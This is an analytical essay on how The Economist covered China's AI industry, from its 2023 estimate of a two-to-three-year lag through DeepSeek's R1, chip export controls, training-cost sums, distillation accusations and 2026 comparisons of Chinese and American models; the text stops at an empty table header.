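# The Economist on China's AI industry, DeepSeek and the AI race

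## The Economist and its view of Chinese AI before DeepSeek

The Economist is a British weekly that has covered politics, business and science since 1843. Its readers include policymakers and business leaders, and Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, put its subscribers at 1.25 million. Its outlook is liberal in the nineteenth-century sense, favouring free trade, individual freedom and limited government intervention. Its support for free trade is relevant here because much of its writing about artificial intelligence (AI) in China concerns the American ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

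At the start of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American system with its R1 model, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026). Until then, The Economist had assumed that America led in the most talked-about kind of AI, and asked how long the lead would last.

### How to read the newspaper

Almost nothing in the weekly issue carries its writer's name. The Economist says on its website that the custom began as a way for the founding editor to look like many people, and that it now lets many writers "speak with a collective voice". Journalists often work on articles together, and editors rewrite some of them heavily. The main exception is special reports, which are collections of articles on a single topic and name their author. Tani found the rule still in force in February 2026, although the newspaper had begun to put its journalists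 on camera in a video series.

Without bylines, a reader has to use the type of article to tell whose view it gives. A leader is an editorial that states The Economist's own opinion, and the staff debate each week's leaders in meetings open to the whole editorial department. A briefing is a long reported article that explains a subject and usually makes no recommendations. The Economist's guide for students and professors calls it "an in-depth study". Reports in the regular sections, such as China or Business, are shorter and mostly set out evidence and other people's views. Columns appear under fixed titles, each in one writer's voice. The Economist's *Column names* (2024) lists Chaguan for China, Schumpeter for business and Banyan for Asia.

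"The Economist thinks" is therefore a fair way to introduce a leader, but in other articles the opinion may belong to a columnist or to an analyst whom a reporter interviewed. The staff don't all agree, either. In The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?*, a former journalist at the newspaper recalled that anonymity suggests a single-minded group to outsiders, although one foreign editor fiercely supported the Vietnam war while the Paris correspondent was a Trotskyist. By its own account, The Economist also works its perspective into its news stories, and a business report can easily end in a verdict, so readers have to check whose claim each sentence is making.

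### Models, weights and chips

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text after training on huge amounts of it. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on LLMs. In 2023 The Economist more often wrote of "foundation models", a slightly wider term that also includes systems for images and sound. Training sets the values of billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters. This is the expensive part, because it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A reasoning model is an LLM that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It does better on mathematics and programming problems but uses more computing power on every question, so a chip shortage hurts its owner after training as well as during it.

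Many companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt the model. The Economist often calls such models "open-source". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, without needing the stronger model's weights. This gives the new model some of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the original cost. Open weights and distillation both help developers who are behind the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time.

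On 7 October 2022 the American government announced export controls that required a licence to send China advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers, or certain machines for making chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips, and applications to supply Chinese-owned factories above a set technical level faced a "presumption of denial". The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China used such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its citizens.

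Officials also had a broader aim. Three weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said America had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the Bureau cited this phrase when it briefed the public on the new rules. A good Chinese chatbot counts against the controls if they exist to keep America as far ahead as possible, but it is little evidence of whether they work if their purpose is to keep chips out of Chinese weapons.

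### Could China win the race?

In January 2022 The Economist's *In search of mastery* doubted that China would soon create a world-beating AI industry. It said that subsidies went to firms that only pretended to work on AI, many of the best Chinese researchers worked abroad, and advanced chips were getting harder to buy. It considered even Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese language model with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, an improvement on somebody else's technology.

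By May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the newspaper was less sure. The article to read is *Just how good can China get at generative AI?*, a business report and not a leader, which The Economist printed in its issue of 13 May 2023 under the title "Model Socialists". It begins with a line from Sullivan's speech about the "outsized importance" of a few technologies, as a specimen of the bombast in Washington and Beijing. (Sullivan was in fact talking about biotechnology and clean energy as well as computing.)

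China had already overtaken America on some measures. Its share of highly cited AI papers passed America's in 2019, and in 2021 it produced 26% of the world's AI conference publications, compared with America's 17%. Nine of the ten institutions that published most were Chinese. Chinese laboratories also held the top five places on one popular benchmark in computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises faces and objects in images.

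In foundation models, however, America was "firmly in front". OpenAI, Google, Meta and several others had powerful systems, while Ernie, the chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu, was "widely seen as less clever". The article adds that Alibaba and Tencent had yet to unveil generative AI of their own. This was wrong about Alibaba. The newspaper's China section had named the company's chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, about three weeks earlier.

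The Economist then gave an estimate that others repeated, that China was two or three years behind. It attributed the figure to "those in the know", without naming them or explaining how they measured the gap. The Week's digest of press comment, *Will China win the race to become the AI superpower?*, reasonably credited the estimate to "analysts", but placed it in a passage headed by "said The Economist" and omitted the second half of The Economist's article. That half contains the newspaper's own forecast, which is considerably more favourable to China.

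### Why papers and chatbots gave different answers

The 26% and 17% figures appear in Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), and other figures in it explain much of the mismatch. The European Union and Britain together produced 20% of conference publications in 2021, also more than America, but hardly anyone would have concluded from this that European chatbots were better than American ones.

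A count of papers covers the whole field of AI, so a country could lead the total and still be weak in natural-language processing, the branch that includes LLMs and had suddenly become important. Of the nearly 500,000 AI publications in 2021, about 59,000 dealt with pattern recognition and 30,000 with computer vision, but only 15,000 with natural-language processing.

A bigger problem is that universities write most of the papers, while companies build most of the models. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academia produced three, because such models require data, computing power and money that few universities have. Companies produced 12.6% of American AI publications in 2021, but only about 5% of Chinese ones. American institutions made 54% of the large language and multimodal models of 2022 (multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text).

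Paper quality is only a partial explanation. American conference papers received 23.9% of citations and Chinese ones 22.0%, although China published about 50% more of them, so the average American conference paper was more influential. In journals, however, China led on citations too, by 29% to 15%. More fundamentally, a paper count covers all of a country's research, while a contest between chatbots depends on each country's best one or two systems.

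Comparing chatbots is also an imperfect test, because the result depends on the language of the questions. Fortune (2023) reported that by August 2023 Baidu was claiming that Ernie beat OpenAI's technology in Chinese, though Baidu was not a neutral judge.

### Three shortages and the ways round them

The Economist blamed China's lag on shortages of data, chips and expertise, but doubted that any of these shortages would hold the country back for long.

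LLMs learn mostly from the open web, where 56% of sites were in English and 1.5% in Chinese. Much of what Chinese people write is in apps such as WeChat, which search engines can't reach. The state's surveillance records had helped companies build face recognition, but they were of little use for training LLMs. But the authorities in Beijing had promised to release 15,880 data sets, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 performed very well in Chinese despite having seen little Chinese text. OpenAI's finding is the stronger counterargument, because if a model carries over what it learns from one language to another, a Chinese company can train on English, as Baidu already did.

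Chips were a harder problem for Chinese firms. More than half of the 26 big Chinese models analysed by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think-tank, depended on processors from Nvidia, the American chip designer. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could probably mass-produce only the kind of chips that TSMC, the Taiwanese leader, had been making three or four years earlier. Yet Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's processors through middlemen, or make do with versions that ran 10% to 30% slower, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. They could also rent Nvidia's processors in data centres abroad, a gap that stayed open for years. The American government did not order overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users until November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to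 American AI* (2026).

China had also gained expertise from the many engineers who studied or worked in America before going home, but fewer were doing so. America granted half as many visas to Chinese students in the first half of 2022 as in the same months of 2019. The Economist thought open-weight models might help China make up for shortages of both chips and people. Its example was Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford had built for less than $600 from the weights of Meta's LLaMA, when training something like GPT-4 cost perhaps $100m. Alpaca matched the original ChatGPT on "some tasks", or on "many tasks" in a slightly longer version of the article, *Just how good can China get at AI?* (2023). The comparison is too favourable to Alpaca, because the $600 excludes what Meta spent training LLaMA, and the Stanford team had also trained Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model, which is distillation.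 Alpaca showed that following existing models was cheap, but not what it would cost to reach the frontier in the first place.

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules that made companies responsible for whatever their chatbots wrote and forbade content that might subvert state power. *Welcome to ChatCCP*, an article in the China section that month, said strict enforcement "would all but halt development of generative AI in China", but experts doubted that the regulator would be strict. The May article treats censorship mainly as a threat to Chinese businesses' use of AI, and does not include it among the reasons for the two or three years.

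### The forecast

The Economist concluded from this that neither country was likely to build "an unbridgeable lead", and that each might well end up with models of similar ability, even if American sanctions made China pay more. It still saw an advantage for America, which was better at spreading new technology through its economy, as it had been in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union produced twice as many science PhDs and still fell behind. Much of this argument came from Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who said that China's successes in high-speed rail and mobile payments might be exceptions, and that its companies had been slow to take up cloud computing and business software. State-owned firms disliked change, and smaller firms lacked technical staff.

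The argument about diffusion is plausible, but the article's closing evidence for it is weak. Private investors had put $13.5bn into Chinese AI startups in 2022, less than a third of the American sum, and The Economist concluded that "the free market has placed its bet". But American sanctions had put off foreign investors, as The Economist noted in its April article, and government money had filled part of the gap, as it reported in January 2022. The low private total could mean that investors saw little future in Chinese AI, or that sanctions had deterred them and the Chinese government was providing the money instead.

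Later figures gave readers little reason to revise this picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 61 notable models from American institutions in 2023 and 15 from Chinese ones, and estimated that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra had cost $191m. Someone who relied on these sources would have begun 2025 expecting the best models to come from America and to cost ever more. They would have expected China, short of chips, to follow at some distance and catch up eventually, if at all. The May 2023 article mentioned only in passing that clever software could get more out of inferior chips. It also described Chinese laboratories as borrowing other developers' open models, which left its readers unprepared for a Chinese company that published the weights of a model near the frontier.

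## The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, while Donald Trump was giving his second inaugural address. Over the next ten days The Economist published a briefing on how Chinese companies had caught up, a leader on how America should respond and, after technology shares crashed, another leader on who would benefit. All three relied on the claim that DeepSeek had trained a model close to the frontier very cheaply.

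### From hedge fund to laboratory

The briefing, *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world* (2025), put China's lag in reasoning models at weeks. In 2023 The Economist had reported a general lag of two or three years. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and within three months DeepSeek and Alibaba had shown their own, ahead of Google. The 2025 estimate is narrower than the earlier one, because it measures how long two companies took to reproduce one technique after OpenAI had shown that it worked. The briefing quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's boss, making a similar point. It also said that American systems could still do things that Chinese ones couldn't, and gave the example of a Google project in which a chatbot operates a web browser.

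DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade shares using AI. According to *DeepSeek poses a challenge to Beijing as much as to Silicon Valley* (2025), The Economist's profile of Liang, the fund put 200m yuan into a separate AI unit in 2019. In 2021 it spent another 1bn yuan on a system with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, when only four other companies in China, all technology giants, had as many. The unit became a separate company, DeepSeek, in 2023. So DeepSeek had money and chips before the American export controls began in October 2022, and it got them without the state-dominated venture-capital industry, which Liang avoided. In this it differed from the subsidised firms that The Economist had criticised in 2022.

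### How DeepSeek built v3 and R1

DeepSeek published v3, the LLM on which R1 is built, in December 2024. The briefing gave it 685bn parameters, against 405bn for Meta's Llama 3.1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671bn, not counting a small extra module in the downloadable files. v3 needs less computing power than either total suggests because it is a "mixture of experts", in which most of the parameters are split into many groups and the model uses only a few groups for each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses about 37bn parameters at a time, whereas Llama 3.1 uses all 405bn. The briefing put the computing power used to train v3 at about a tenth of Llama's, but didn't mention this design, which probably explains most of the saving.

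It did mention three other methods, and quoted Nic Lane of Cambridge University, who saw a series of marginal improvements rather than one big innovation. The first method was to round numbers more coarsely, doing most of the large multiplications in 8-bit numbers, which use half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how DeepSeek kept the rounding errors small. It left the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, gave each block of numbers its own scale so that one large value wouldn't make the rest less accurate, and regularly copied running totals into 32-bit form.

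DeepSeek also made communication between its chips more efficient. Its H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, exchange data more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere. DeepSeek wrote its own code to handle this traffic and scheduled the work so that chips could send data and calculate at the same time. Finally, it tuned v3 on the output of an R1-series model, so that v3 picked up some of R1's self-checking. This distillation from one DeepSeek model to another cost very little.

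R1 itself started from the untuned version of v3. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company had the model attempt each mathematics problem several times and gave every attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then strengthened the attempts that did better than their group, according to the formula

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

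If 4 of 16 attempts are right, for example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going, but DeepSeek's does not. In an experimental version trained almost entirely this way, accuracy on the hardest problems in one mathematics test rose from about 55% to 90%.

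By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on a competition for American high-school students, and came close in competitive programming. It was much weaker on a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30% to o1's 47%. The Economist's later judgement that DeepSeek's models were "practically as good" as those of Google and OpenAI was therefore fair for problems with checkable answers but generous for general knowledge.

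### The cost sum

The technical report multiplies the hours that the chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of v3 | 2,664,000 | $5.328m |
| Extending v3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238m |
| Tuning v3 | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| **Total for v3** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576m** |

On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the main stage of training would take about 54 days. The company later said that turning v3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, at a cost of $294,000. The profile of Liang applied the figure of less than $6m to R1. DeepSeek had given that figure only for v3, but the two costs together still come to only $5.87m.

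The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training compute to v3's size and the amount of text it learned from, and predicted about 2.5m chip-hours. The paper concluded that DeepSeek had followed the known relation between a model's size and its cost.

The sum's omissions are more important. The technical report says that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also omits salaries, the cost of chips standing idle between runs, and the cost of serving users afterwards. High-Flyer spent about $140m in 2021 alone, at the exchange rate The Economist used, or 25 times that sum, and the company did use A100 chips for early experiments on R1.

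The briefing carefully called the sum an "estimated cost" of finding v3's parameters. The first leader said that DeepSeek's owner "says it spent under $6mn", which presents a calculation based on an assumed rental rate as actual spending. The $5.6m does not cover the cost of starting a company like DeepSeek, but comparing it with figures for other training runs is reasonable if they count the same things. Stanford's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, for instance, also covers only computing power.

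### The first leader: a dilemma for Trump

The first leader, *Chinese AI is catching up, posing a dilemma for Donald Trump*, which the magazine Al Majalla republished, based an economic argument on DeepSeek's cheap training run. Web search and social networking became winner-takes-all markets because a rival had to spend enormous sums before it could compete, while each extra search cost the incumbent almost nothing. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, also favoured the incumbent. DeepSeek had now cut the fixed cost of building a model, while reasoning models had raised the cost of each query. If both trends continued, The Economist argued, many companies and countries would build their own models, including specialised ones that answered with less work.

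The average cost of a query is the fixed cost of building the model divided by the number of queries, plus the cost of running one query. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model costs $100m to build and 0.1 cents per query to run. A company with 10bn queries then pays 1.1 cents for each, while a rival with 1bn queries pays 10.1 cents, about nine times as much. If the model instead costs $6m to build and 1 cent per query to run, the large company pays 1.06 cents per query and the small one 1.6 cents. The small company can survive that difference, especially if its product is better for some purpose.

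The argument is sound if the $6m is a good guide to the fixed cost, but a newcomer also has to pay for the research and failed experiments that the figure leaves out. It also depends on users accepting a model slightly behind the best. Expensive queries favour whoever owns the most chips, which was not China, so they are a further problem for newcomers.

The Economist saw one case in which winner-takes-all economics might return. If China stayed close to the frontier, it might be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at most intellectual tasks, and could then gain more than a military advantage. The Economist also feared that, even without superintelligence, the worldwide use of Chinese AI would give the Communist Party "enormous political influence", at least as worrying as the propaganda threat from TikTok.

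The Economist therefore advised Trump to clear legal obstacles to data centres, make it easy to hire foreign engineers, and reform defence procurement so that the armed forces would adopt AI faster. It also told him to keep the ban on exporting the best chips to China. Biden's officials had conceded that the ban failed to contain Chinese AI, but The Economist didn't conclude that it had achieved nothing. It argued that AI could, in the worst case, be as deadly as nuclear weapons, and that America would never sell an adversary parts for those, even if the adversary could get them elsewhere.

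The comparison with nuclear weapons is the weaker part of this case, because most AI chips do civilian work and parts for bombs don't. The claim that Chinese AI would be stronger still with easy access to the best chips is more convincing. DeepSeek already had its efficient methods by January 2025. If America had lifted the ban, DeepSeek would have kept those methods and could have used the extra chips to apply them to larger models. This is true even if scarcity forced DeepSeek to become efficient, as The Economist itself said a week later. Besides, v3 is weak evidence about whether a strict ban works, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until America tightened the rules in October 2023.

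The leader considered paring back Biden's "AI diffusion rule", which set out which countries could have American AI technology, more important than keeping the ban. The rule was meant to tie other countries to American AI, but technology companies said that red tape would drive those countries away. The leader found this argument more convincing with every Chinese advance, because India or Indonesia now had an alternative. It didn't discuss the opposing risk that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's processors in third countries, as some already did. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

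### The crash and the second leader

On 27 January, a week after R1's release, investors wiped around $1trn off the value of America's listed technology companies, $600bn of it from Nvidia. The journalist Garrison Lovely called Nvidia's loss a record in *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*. Shares in companies that would have supplied turbines and uranium to power data centres also fell.

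The second leader, which the Australian newspaper The Nightly reprinted as *Consumers, government and even Apple will be winners*, attributed the fall to a loss of expected monopoly profits. Altman had told investors for years that staying at the frontier required vast sums, so they had bet that a handful of companies would dominate. If a follower could catch up for a fraction of the cost, those profits were at risk. The Economist welcomed this. Apple, which had not spent billions on AI, could choose among cheap models, and smaller laboratories such as France's Mistral could copy DeepSeek's methods. But "the real winners will be consumers", because producers would be unable to charge them as much.

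The leader also expected total spending on AI to hold up, because of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient use of coal would make Britain burn more of it. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that this happens only if demand responds strongly to price. If a new method lets one chip answer ten times as many questions, the world needs more chips only if people ask more than ten times as many questions. The second leader thought the paradox would "surely come into play", since DeepSeek charged $1 per million tokens and Anthropic $15, and low prices would make many new uses affordable.

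Not everyone at The Economist was so sure. An economics article from about the same time pointed out that extra demand usually cancels only part of the saving from greater efficiency, and that just 5% of American firms were using AI. Many of the firms not using it found it hard to use or irrelevant to their business, and a lower price doesn't solve either problem.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue has almost tripled since the crash. It was $39.3bn in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash, and $115.8bn in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% in a year. Data-centre revenue rose 110% to $107.6bn over the same year. The company expected revenue of about $130bn in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

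Investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected cheap models to reduce spending on chips were wrong. The figures are weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because companies may have bought the extra chips to train larger models or run reasoning models, regardless of token prices. They also count against another of the leader's expectations, that producers' profits would pass to users. Cheaper models may well have helped consumers, but Nvidia, the largest supplier of chips, still kept $65.3bn, or 56%, of its quarterly revenue as net profit.

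### Do the two leaders agree?

The two leaders mostly agree on the economics. Both expected cheap training to produce more competitors, which would weaken the American giants. They differ over the price of using a model, which the first expected to rise and the second to fall. Both can be right, because the price per token fell while reasoning models used many more tokens per question. The worked mathematics solutions that DeepSeek used to tune R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens. A solution of that length would cost 0.6 cents at $1 per million tokens and 9 cents at $15.

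The two leaders' politics are harder to reconcile. The first treated the spread of Chinese AI as a danger, while the second argued for cheap, widespread AI that no single country or company controlled, and presented DeepSeek's success as a sign that this was possible. They differ partly because the first advised an American president on how to keep his country's lead, while the second explained to readers who would gain if that lead were lost. The Strategist's *Will DeepSeek upend US tech dominance?* supported the second view, arguing that DeepSeek was better understood as a startup challenging an oligopoly than as a stand-in for China.

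The Economist could have brought its two positions closer by distinguishing DeepSeek's open weights from its app. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of R1 that a company in India has downloaded. But DeepSeek controls the answers in its app, which became the most downloaded on the iPhone within days, much as TikTok's owner controls its feed. Even downloaded weights can carry political biases from training, and the briefing had described v3 starting to answer a question about Taiwan, then deleting its words and suggesting another subject. Neither editorial drew this distinction, and the second didn't say whether The Economist still supported the chip bans. An effective ban would help keep the best AI under American control, so The Economist needed to explain how it could hold both positions.

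### The distillation dispute

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, against its terms of service. The Economist addressed the complaint in two sentences of its second leader, arguing that R1 would remain "a ground-breaking innovation" even if the claim were true, and that the ease with which DeepSeek had improved efficiency suggested many more such gains were possible.

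This was right about the engineering, since copying a chatbot's answers can't produce 8-bit training or faster links between chips. But the complaint matters a good deal for the leader's economic argument. If it is true, DeepSeek's low costs, like Alpaca's, don't show that reaching the frontier first has become cheaper, and somebody still needs a reason to pay for getting there first.

DeepSeek responded in an updated version of the R1 paper. The company says it trained the base version of v3 only on web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. It admits that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so v3 may have learned from them indirectly, but says it did not include such text on purpose. It also says its own models produced the reasoning examples it used later.

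In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, rejected this account. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through intermediaries that hid who was making the requests. They said DeepSeek had done this since at least late 2024 to train R1 and v3, and called the $5.6m figure misleading because it left out the true cost of these data.

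The advisory names twelve American models as sources for R1 and v3, but most of them, including GPT-5 and all the Claude models on the list, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither is a reasoning model, and OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek may still have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but the list doesn't explain where R1 got its ability to reason.

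China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused America of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). These replies defend distillation in general but don't address the advisory's claims about particular companies.

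Stronger evidence that distillation is widespread came in November 2026 from a Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a paper from November 2024, two months before R1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. So Chinese researchers were already training on o1's answers, whether or not DeepSeek was.

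Reuters cited an American official who said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

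## How far behind China was, from August 2025 to 2026

*Six months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, China speeds on with AI* (2025) noted that three Chinese laboratories had just released models that ranked among the world's best, but it did not estimate how close they were to American ones. By then The Economist was more interested in China's change of emphasis from building the most advanced models to putting good ones to work in business, industry and government.

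### Applications before the frontier

In May 2023 The Economist had expected America to keep an advantage because it was better at spreading new technology through its economy. Chinese enthusiasts were now arguing that China would win the same way. Gartner, a consultancy, found that the share of surveyed firms in Greater China using generative AI rose from about 8% in June 2024 to 43% within a year. But Accenture, another consultancy, found that although 46% of Chinese firms had integrated the technology broadly, only 9% had seen a real benefit in productivity or profit.

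Some of the demand came from the state. When Rokid, a startup that makes AI-equipped glasses, applied to a district government for a subsidy, it received 3m yuan ($420,000) within eight minutes. State museums lent the glasses to visitors, and power workers used them to find faults in transmission lines. More than 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek, and researchers at Tsinghua University asked whether the hospitals were moving "too fast, too soon". Xi Jinping, China's leader, also asked whether every province needed an AI industry. Local officials who adopt AI to please their superiors raise the adoption figures whether or not the software is useful.

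Xi had set the direction in April 2025, at a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, collected specialists' readings of the official account in its *Forum*. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thought it could win through adoption, without racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The state would provide money and organisation but leave breakthroughs to the market, so it would improve access to data and computing power across the country rather than pick a national AGI champion. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the account mentioned neither LLMs nor AGI, and that the expert who addressed the Politburo specialised in computer vision.

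Xi also told officials to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software, so that Chinese AI would not depend on foreigners. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society took this as a response to the danger of falling behind, and said it was "game on for AI supremacy". The Wire China later called it a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment meant Chinese laboratories were neglecting the frontier. The term "applications-first" describes what the government encourages and pays for much better than it describes what companies such as DeepSeek are trying to build.

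### Another AI moment

The Economist returned to the gap in June 2026, when *China is having another AI moment* (2026) opened by saying that America's lead "may be at its smallest in over a year". It credited a new model, almost certainly GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released with open weights on 13 June, eight days before the article appeared.

The opening doesn't give a measure for its claim, and the claim is wrong on at least one measure. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb tracks how many months earlier a proprietary model had reached each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular combination of tests. GLM-5.2 matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was 3.4 months behind. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an earlier Chinese model, had been only 2.2 months behind.

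The claim is easier to defend for models that people could use that week. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 earlier in June, and it immediately topped public leaderboards. About 72 hours later, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Daily Driver*, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals on national-security grounds, and the company withdrew the model for everyone. GLM-5.2 came out the next day. America's lead in available models had shrunk partly because the government's order had led Anthropic to withdraw the best one.

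### Kimi K3 and the price of a task

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8trn parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's v3. It promised to publish the weights later that month. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's boss, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for at least another six months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", citing a test of web-page programming in which K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

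The Economist was more measured. Its article *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, which The Nightly reprinted, called K3 "only slightly less capable" than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The article was mainly about the financial threat to American developers, who were spending enormous sums on each new model while rivals gave away ones nearly as good within months.

Artificial Analysis, the research firm behind the index, also records what each model costs per task in its tests. DeepSeek's most capable model averaged $0.04, K3 $0.95 and Fable $2.75. At those averages, a customer who switched from Fable to K3 would save about two-thirds and stay near the frontier. Switching to DeepSeek's model would save more than 98%, but that model is weaker.

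These averages don't show how often each model succeeds. K3 would be cheaper per completed task if it completed at least 35% as many tasks as Fable (0.95 ÷ 2.75), not counting the time people spend finding and correcting its mistakes. That threshold is easy to meet in most office work, but the model's price hardly matters when one undetected error is expensive.

The Economist gave two reasons for the low prices. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so they design models to run efficiently, often as mixtures of experts like V3. And almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, which drives down profit margins. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. The lower price is good for customers but awkward for DeepSeek, because the outside provider does not have to recover the model's development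 costs.

Open-weight models appealed to companies partly because of their price and partly because a company can switch between providers or run the model on its own servers. When Fable was unavailable for three weeks, many companies began to worry about relying on a single laboratory. Raffi Krikorian, chief technologist at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called the episode a "shot across the bow".

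### Why use is not capability

The article's most striking figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. In May 2026 its customers used about as many tokens from the top Chinese laboratories as from the top American ones. In June American use rose by two-thirds, while Chinese use tripled. If each side's use in May was 100, June's figures were 167 and 300, and the Chinese share of the two combined was

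300 ÷ (300 + 167) ≈ 64%

The figure doesn't mean that Chinese models had become better. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, since a model that writes longer chains of reasoning uses more of them to reach the same answer. If, hypothetically, an American token cost five times as much as a Chinese one, Chinese laboratories would have received about 26% of the money in June.

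Customers also tend to give cheap models the easier work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that open models would gain share mainly in repetitive automation. Fable also disappeared in June, so some of the growth in the use of Chinese models probably came from customers who would have preferred an American one. The OpenRouter figures do support The Economist's main point, that American developers faced much stiffer competition on price and reliability of supply.

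### How many months?

A gap in months normally looks backwards: it is the time since the leader first reached the score that the follower has now. The answer varies a good deal with the choice of tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared K3's position on two indexes. Artificial Analysis chooses how much each test counts, and gives 58% of the weight to short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, instead estimates the difficulty of each test from the results of many models. In its simplest form the method is

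expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. A high score on a hard test therefore raises a model's rating more than a high score on a test that most models pass.

Epoch AI has used its index to average the lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, Barry applied the same approach to cybersecurity alone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high.

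| Estimate | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
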